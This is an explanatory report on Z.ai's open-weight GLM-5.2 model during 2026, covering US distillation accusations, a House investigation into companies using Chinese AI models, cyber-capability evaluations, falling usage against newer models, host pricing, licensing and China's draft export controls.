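On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running distillation campaigns against US AI models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies called the companies' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" and believed the Chinese government probably knew about them. According to MeriTalk, the agencies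 said the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The targeted models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the advisory accepted distillation itself as a useful research technique.

The totals cover all six companies, so they don't show how much Z.ai took or how much GLM-5.2 benefited. Billions of tokens is far fewer than the trillions used in a large model's initial training, although a small set of good answers can help a lot in later training. The House chairmen nevertheless concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They had received classified briefings and may have seen stronger evidence.

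Researchers at the software company Graphistry made a more specific accusation, that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Distillation from Opus 4.8 can explain little of GLM-5.2's ability. Opus 4.8 had been on Anthropic's price list for only about two weeks when Z.ai began testing GLM-5.2 with subscribers, so Z.ai could have used its answers only late in training.

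Distillation can affect users as well as developers. Just Security cites research suggesting that a distilled model may keep much of the original's ability but lose some of its safety limits. Users also face a legal risk, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has talked of sanctions over distillation. If the Treasury blocked Z.ai, Americans would generally have to stop paying it or doing other business with it, which the Entity List doesn't require. The effect on copies that companies had already downloaded for free is less clear.

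### The House investigation

The investigation began on 29 April, seven weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.2. Two Republican House committee chairmen, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere. Their announcement, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax as examples of Chinese developers, but not Zhipu.

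Airbnb had been open about its reasons for using Alibaba's Qwen. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* quotes Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, calling the model "fast and cheap".

On 31 July, the chairmen announced that they had also written to DoorDash. In the letter, they acknowledged that American companies may choose Chinese models for "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). They had noticed a post by DoorDash's Andy Fang, who has spoken publicly about giving simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi.

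The chairmen published their 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. It describes how the three companies used Chinese models.

| Company | Chinese models | Use | GLM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | About 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts; summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day | No |
| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot AI | The starting point for Composer 2, the main model in Cursor | No |
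| DoorDash | 25 model families | Several uses, including one model inside a larger system | Possibly |

DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. Neither IANS nor Bot Mutiny lists the 25 families DoorDash went on to use, so GLM models may be among them. DoorDash counted a family if it had cost at least $5,000 to run, so all 25 may have cost as little as $125,000. This suggests that DoorDash was trying out many models more than it was relying heavily on them.

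Airbnb and DoorDash said they had not paid any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Spending data can therefore miss a lot of use of Chinese models, including any use of GLM-5.2 on companies' own machines.

The chairmen also reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for sharing open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because a company may serve millions of customers from one download, and a researcher may download ten models and discard them all.

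Roughly the first 20 pages do not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law, according to Bot Mutiny, which read them. None of the companies immediately answered questions from the news site The Record, but all three had given the committees documents and briefings.

### The annex on Zhipu

The report includes a public annex, at most about a page long, titled "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force". The Cyberspace Force is the Chinese military's cyber operations branch. The chairmen also prepared a classified annex.

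The committees' research into Chinese military purchasing also covered other developers. IANS reports that a July tender for a military cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Such tenders don't prove that the developers cooperated, because anyone, including an army, can download an open-weight model.

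Evidence that Zhipu itself worked with the Cyberspace Force would be more serious, because it would give companies a stronger reason to avoid Z.ai's API and to distrust the weights. It would not mean that Z.ai could access data on a customer's own server.

### Which Zhipu model NIST called the most cyber-capable

The chairmen wrote in their report that NIST had identified "Zhipu's model" as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. They meant GLM-5.3, not GLM-5.2. A post on Anthropic's website, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), attributes the finding to NIST's center and dates it to 17 September.

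In July, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 had probably been the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, though well behind the strongest closed American models. The UK's AISI also ranked it first among open-weight models in separate tests. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, outperformed it.

The center found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but that American models were stricter in some sensitive areas. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

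These findings are mainly about what attackers could do with GLM-5.2. Attackers would still have the model if a company stopped using it to write accounting software. The results on agent hijacking and the quality of the model's code matter more to such a company.

### What the chairmen want to restrict

The report makes 12 recommendations. They include building American open-weight models, setting a standard for recording where models come from and testing Chinese models systematically, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

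A power company might therefore have to keep GLM-5.2 out of the systems that control its grid. The bans that Smalley and Bot Mutiny describe would not apply to a software start-up with no federal contracts and no role in critical infrastructure.

The chairmen justified early action by comparing Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash's answers weaken the comparison, since the company said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. The Composer 2 case supports the comparison in another way, because a company can rename and adapt a model until customers no longer know where it came from.

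Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told Smalley that companies and utilities "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. His prediction is too sweeping for companies that host Chinese models on American servers, which removes one of the main risks.

In *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, Chinese industry experts said instead that US lawmakers were acting mainly for political reasons and feared losing America's technological lead. They also warned that such scrutiny would raise costs for American companies and consumers. This is plausible for companies that would have to return to a more expensive model.

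The committees seem to have recognised this problem. In July, an aide said the committees were examining whether companies had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to Slashdot. Without a good American open-weight model, a ban would leave companies with the high bills and uncertain access that had led some of them to consider GLM-5.2.

The chairmen's report didn't change the law. Slashdot noted in July that American companies were free to use Chinese models, and Congress or federal agencies would still have to adopt the restrictions the chairmen were recommending in November. Government contractors also have to check their contracts, because an agency can set stricter terms for its suppliers than the law does.

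## August to December 2026: GLM-5.2 against newer models

Developers kept moving work to Chinese open-weight models after July, but most developers probably did not stay with GLM-5.2. Its use on OpenRouter had begun to fall by the end of July, and Z.ai announced a stronger model in August. By December GLM-5.2 was two versions old, and several hosts sold it for half its original price or less.

### Kimi K3 and three newer GLM models

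Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights. Tunguz puts its size at 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times that of GLM-5.2. Its output tokens cost $15 per million, more than three times GLM-5.2's price. K3's daily volume still tripled between its launch week and the last week of July, when it ranked eighth on Vercel's gateway, according to the company's *AI Gateway Production Index — August 2026* (2026).

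Z.ai then released three models of its own.

| | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 13 June | 14 August | late August | 23 November |
| Input, per million tokens | $1.40 | $1.40 | $0.15 | $1.40 |
| Output, per million tokens | $4.40 | $4.40 | $0.50 | $4.40 |
| Image input | no | no | yes | yes |
| Licence for the weights | MIT | Z.ai's own | MIT | unclear |

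GLM-5.3-Flash is much cheaper to use than GLM-5.2. Without caching, an agent that reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost 35 cents on GLM-5.3-Flash, about a ninth of the $3.24 it costs on GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them per token, according to the technology news site TechNode. GLM-5.2 uses more than twice as many per token. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously as "Ox Alpha", as it had offered GLM-5 as "Pony Alpha" in February.

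GLM-5.3 was the direct replacement for GLM-5.2, at the same price. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a newer version of the command-line test, compared with 4.6 for GLM-5.2 (reproduced in Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

GLM-5.4 can read screenshots and diagrams, which GLM-5.2's users had missed most. It is also Z.ai's first "Loop Transformer". In an ordinary model, each token passes through every layer once. According to the French developer Mistral, which hosts the model, GLM-5.4 runs a group of 28 layers twice so that the second pass can refine the result of the first. If GLM-5.4 has 78 layers, as GLM-5.2 does, and runs the other 50 once, each token passes through the equivalent of 106 layers, which takes about a third more computation but adds no parameters.

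Z.ai opened the GLM-5.4 API on 2 December at the same price as its previous model, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). The company also said its next model will be much larger and will arrive soon, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

### Newer Claude and GPT models

The American models of June were also soon out of date. On 2 November, Databricks, whose gateway serves thousands of large companies, listed Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol among the models in use. Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) announced newer flagship models.

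Anthropic's best models remained expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* gives a blended price of $7.20 per million tokens for Fable 5.1, against $0.90 for GLM-5.2. The same mix of tokens cost $7.70 on Fable 5 in June, so the newer model was only about 6% cheaper.

### Why GLM-5.2's score fell from 51 to 34

In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The later comparison gives it 34, against 53 for Fable 5.1. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced version 4.1 of the index, which had nine evaluations, with version 4.3, which has ten. The model's published weights had not changed, and the two scores can't be compared directly because they are on different scales.

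Terminal-Bench scores can change greatly between versions of the test. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on version 2.1 and 4.6 on version 3.0. The older version may have been too easy to separate strong models. The current Intelligence Index uses version 4.0.

On the same version of the benchmark, where scores are comparable, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 47 at its lowest effort setting. GLM-5.2 scored 34 at its highest setting and 22 with reasoning switched off.

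GLM-5.2's cost advantage also shrank in the newer tests. It cost $0.96 per task, twice as much as in June at the same list price, so it must have used many more tokens. Fable 5.1 at low effort scored 13 points higher and cost $2.37 per task, about two and a half times as much, although its price per token was eight times as high. The higher score mattered little for work that GLM-5.2 could already do well.

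### How quickly developers stopped using it

*OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund's analysis for the research company Sacra, puts Z.ai's summer traffic on OpenRouter at about 570 billion tokens a day. DeepSeek had 3 trillion, Tencent 1.8 trillion and Xiaomi about 760 billion. GLM-5.2 alone averaged 521 billion a day in its best week, in mid-July, so the Z.ai figure probably describes the peak and doesn't show that use lasted.

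The best evidence that it did not last comes from Vercel. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports that models on its gateway had a half-life of six weeks, and that most traffic ran on models less than two months old. If use of a model halves every six weeks after its peak, then after *t* weeks:

Remaining use = peak use × 0.5^(*t*/6)

GLM-5.2's weekly tokens on OpenRouter fell from a peak of 3.65 trillion in mid-July to 2.89 trillion two weeks later. That is 79% of the peak, the share expected after two weeks. At that rate, usage would have fallen to about 460 billion tokens a week, an eighth of the peak, by the third week of November.

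That last number is only an extrapolation. It applies an average from Vercel's gateway to one model on OpenRouter, and two weeks of decline are too few to establish a trend. Open-weight models may also lose traffic more slowly, since hosts can keep selling them after the developer has moved on. But GLM-5.2 would have had to be very unusual to keep most of its July traffic until December.

### Open-weight models kept growing

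Open-weight models as a group kept gaining share as GLM-5.2 declined. They handled 28.4% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway on 24 June and 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Over the whole of August, they averaged 56% of tokens and accounted for 14% of estimated spending (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026). In October, heise online (2026) reported that their token share had passed 70%.

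Much of August's growth seems to have gone to models cheaper than GLM-5.2. In July, open-weight models had 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending, so their average token cost 24% of the gateway's average. In August it cost 25% of the gateway's average, which had fallen by 23.2%, a figure that Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, attributes to Vercel's index. The average open-weight token therefore became about a fifth cheaper within a month. It should have become more expensive if customers had mainly been adding GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the two expensive open-weight models of July.

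OpenRouter's figures support this. In late August, Tunguz found that open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens he could classify as open or closed. He also found that their use jumps when several new models arrive close together, and that the lead keeps changing. He names Xiaomi's MiMo, Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Hy3 and DeepSeek's models among those that reshuffled the market, but no GLM model.

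The change was much smaller among businesses in general. Between January and July, the share of Ramp's AI-spending customers that paid a model-serving platform rose by 1.6 percentage points, to 6.1%. In July, 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI, according to Fortune. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company, and that new buyers still chose the established American developers.

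Gateways and payment records both miss a lot of traffic. Fireworks says it alone serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about five times OpenRouter's summer average. It also says over 95% of its traffic comes from models adapted to customers' own data, so unmodified GLM-5.2 can have been only a small part of it. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". Lambert also notes that he has not seen the largest cloud companies break down usage by type of model.

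### Where GLM-5.2's users went

Nobody has published the team-by-team histories needed to track which models GLM-5.2's users switched to. The most likely replacements are newer GLM models and other Chinese models.

Moving to GLM-5.3 took the least effort, because a developer only had to change the model's name. The list price was also the same. Fireworks pushed customers toward it by taking GLM-5.2 off its shared service in September. A company that wanted image input or a lower bill could choose GLM-5.3-Flash and keep the MIT licence.

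Some users moved to Kimi K3, as Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian did within days of its release. GLM-5.2's traffic on OpenRouter peaked in the week K3 came out, which may be a coincidence. Vercel describes the demand for K3 as "new rather than diverted", but its evidence is that Moonshot's older models lost little traffic, which doesn't show whether work moved from GLM-5.2 to K3.

Two companies that built their own models in August also started from other Chinese developers' open weights. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3. Thomson Reuters built Thomson-1 from a version of Alibaba's Qwen, and gave it document-review tasks that had previously run on Claude.

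A large-scale return to American closed models is unlikely, at least on Vercel, where the open-weight share of tokens rose in every month from June onwards for which figures were published. Many teams could also use several models at once. Constellation Research cites Vercel data showing that teams with more than 10 million requests a month regularly used an average of 35 models. Such a team can add GLM-5.3 for coding and Fable 5.1 for its hardest problems, and keep GLM-5.2 wherever it still works.

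### Cheaper GLM-5.2 from other hosts

Z.ai never cut GLM-5.2's list price, but competition between hosts pushed their prices down, as Martin Alderson had predicted in June. The table uses prices from *GLM 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* on 29 October and the same job as before, with 2 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens.

| Seller | Input | Cached input | Output | Job without caching | Job with 95% cached |
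|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, 8-bit | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $3.24 | $1.07 |
| Novita, 8-bit | $0.65 | $0.121 | $2.04 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| DeepInfra, 4-bit | $0.563 | $0.105 | $1.80 | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| Wafer (US), 4-bit | $0.006 | $0.005 | $7.00 | $0.71 | $0.71 |

Novita charged less than half as much as Z.ai for a version stored at the same precision. Wafer charged almost nothing for input but more for output, so it was the cheapest of the four only without caching. Buyers had to calculate the cost of their own work, because the site's headline price of $0.006 for input and $1.50 for output combines different sellers' prices.

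Baseten, Friendli, GMI Cloud and Mistral still charged $1.40 and $4.40 in October, though Baseten and Mistral had a lower price for cached input. On GLM-5.4's second day, six of its seven sellers charged Z.ai's list price and the seventh charged $1.20 and $4.00, according to ModelIndex.ai's *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Z.ai's own service was again less reliable at launch, with 88% availability compared with more than 99% for every other seller.

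### How American developers responded on price

OpenAI competed with low-priced models. It cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and it also offered GPT-5-Nano, whose tokens cost about a sixth of the average on Vercel's gateway. Nano accounted for 85% of OpenAI's token growth there in July, and the average price of an OpenAI token fell 42% from June.

Anthropic had no comparable low-cost model. Its cheapest, Haiku 4.5, cost just over two thirds of the gateway's average, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost a sixteenth. Vercel concludes that customers who wanted to cut costs could stay with OpenAI or Google but had to leave Anthropic. Anthropic's average price per token rose from 3.4 times the average for other providers in June to 4.4 times in July, partly because Fable 5 had returned.

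That month's savings came mostly from customers sending more of their work to cheap models, not from price cuts. The average price per token fell by 13.6%, and Vercel calculated that it would have stayed flat if customers had kept June's mix of models.

### New licences and a share of the hosts' revenue

GLM-5.2's MIT licence did not entitle Z.ai to a share of other hosts' revenue from the model. Chinese developers began to ask for such a share in the second half of the year. According to Fortune, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from Kimi K3. At 30%, Moonshot would receive $4.50 on $15 of output, slightly more than GLM-5.2's list price for a million output tokens.

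Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under its own licence, according to the Hugging Face page *GLM-5.3*, but kept the MIT licence for *GLM-5.3-Flash*. In October Amazon's Bedrock service added GLM-5.3 under a usage-based payment agreement, 第一财经 reported. The House chairmen had this kind of change in mind when they warned about Chinese licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate. A small company renting GLM-5.3 from a host may not notice the difference, but the host's costs can rise if it also has to pay the developer.

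### Are GLM-5.4's weights out?

GLM-5.4's weights were probably available by 3 December. On 23 November, Z.ai said it would publish them "after completing necessary safety hardening" (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). Only Coding Plan subscribers could use the model then. On 3 December, ModelIndex.ai labelled it open-weight and linked to a Hugging Face page for the weights.

Mistral had also put GLM-5.4 on its own European servers the day before, which required having the model's weights. Z.ai could have supplied the weights privately to a few hosts, so this does not quite prove a public release.

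Z.ai had set the precedent for the delay with GLM-5.3, whose weights it held back for two weeks because, it said, the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. GLM-5.2's weights had come out three days after its launch. Developers who wanted to run the newest GLM model themselves could no longer assume they could download it soon after its announcement.

### China's draft export controls

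On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. GLM-5.2's published weights should therefore be exempt. The draft also doesn't cover access through websites, apps or APIs, so foreign customers could keep using Z.ai's own service.

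Access to future models is less certain. The draft export list covers deploying restricted models overseas, although open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Even so, Mistral was selling access to GLM-5.4 on European machines less than seven weeks after the proposal.
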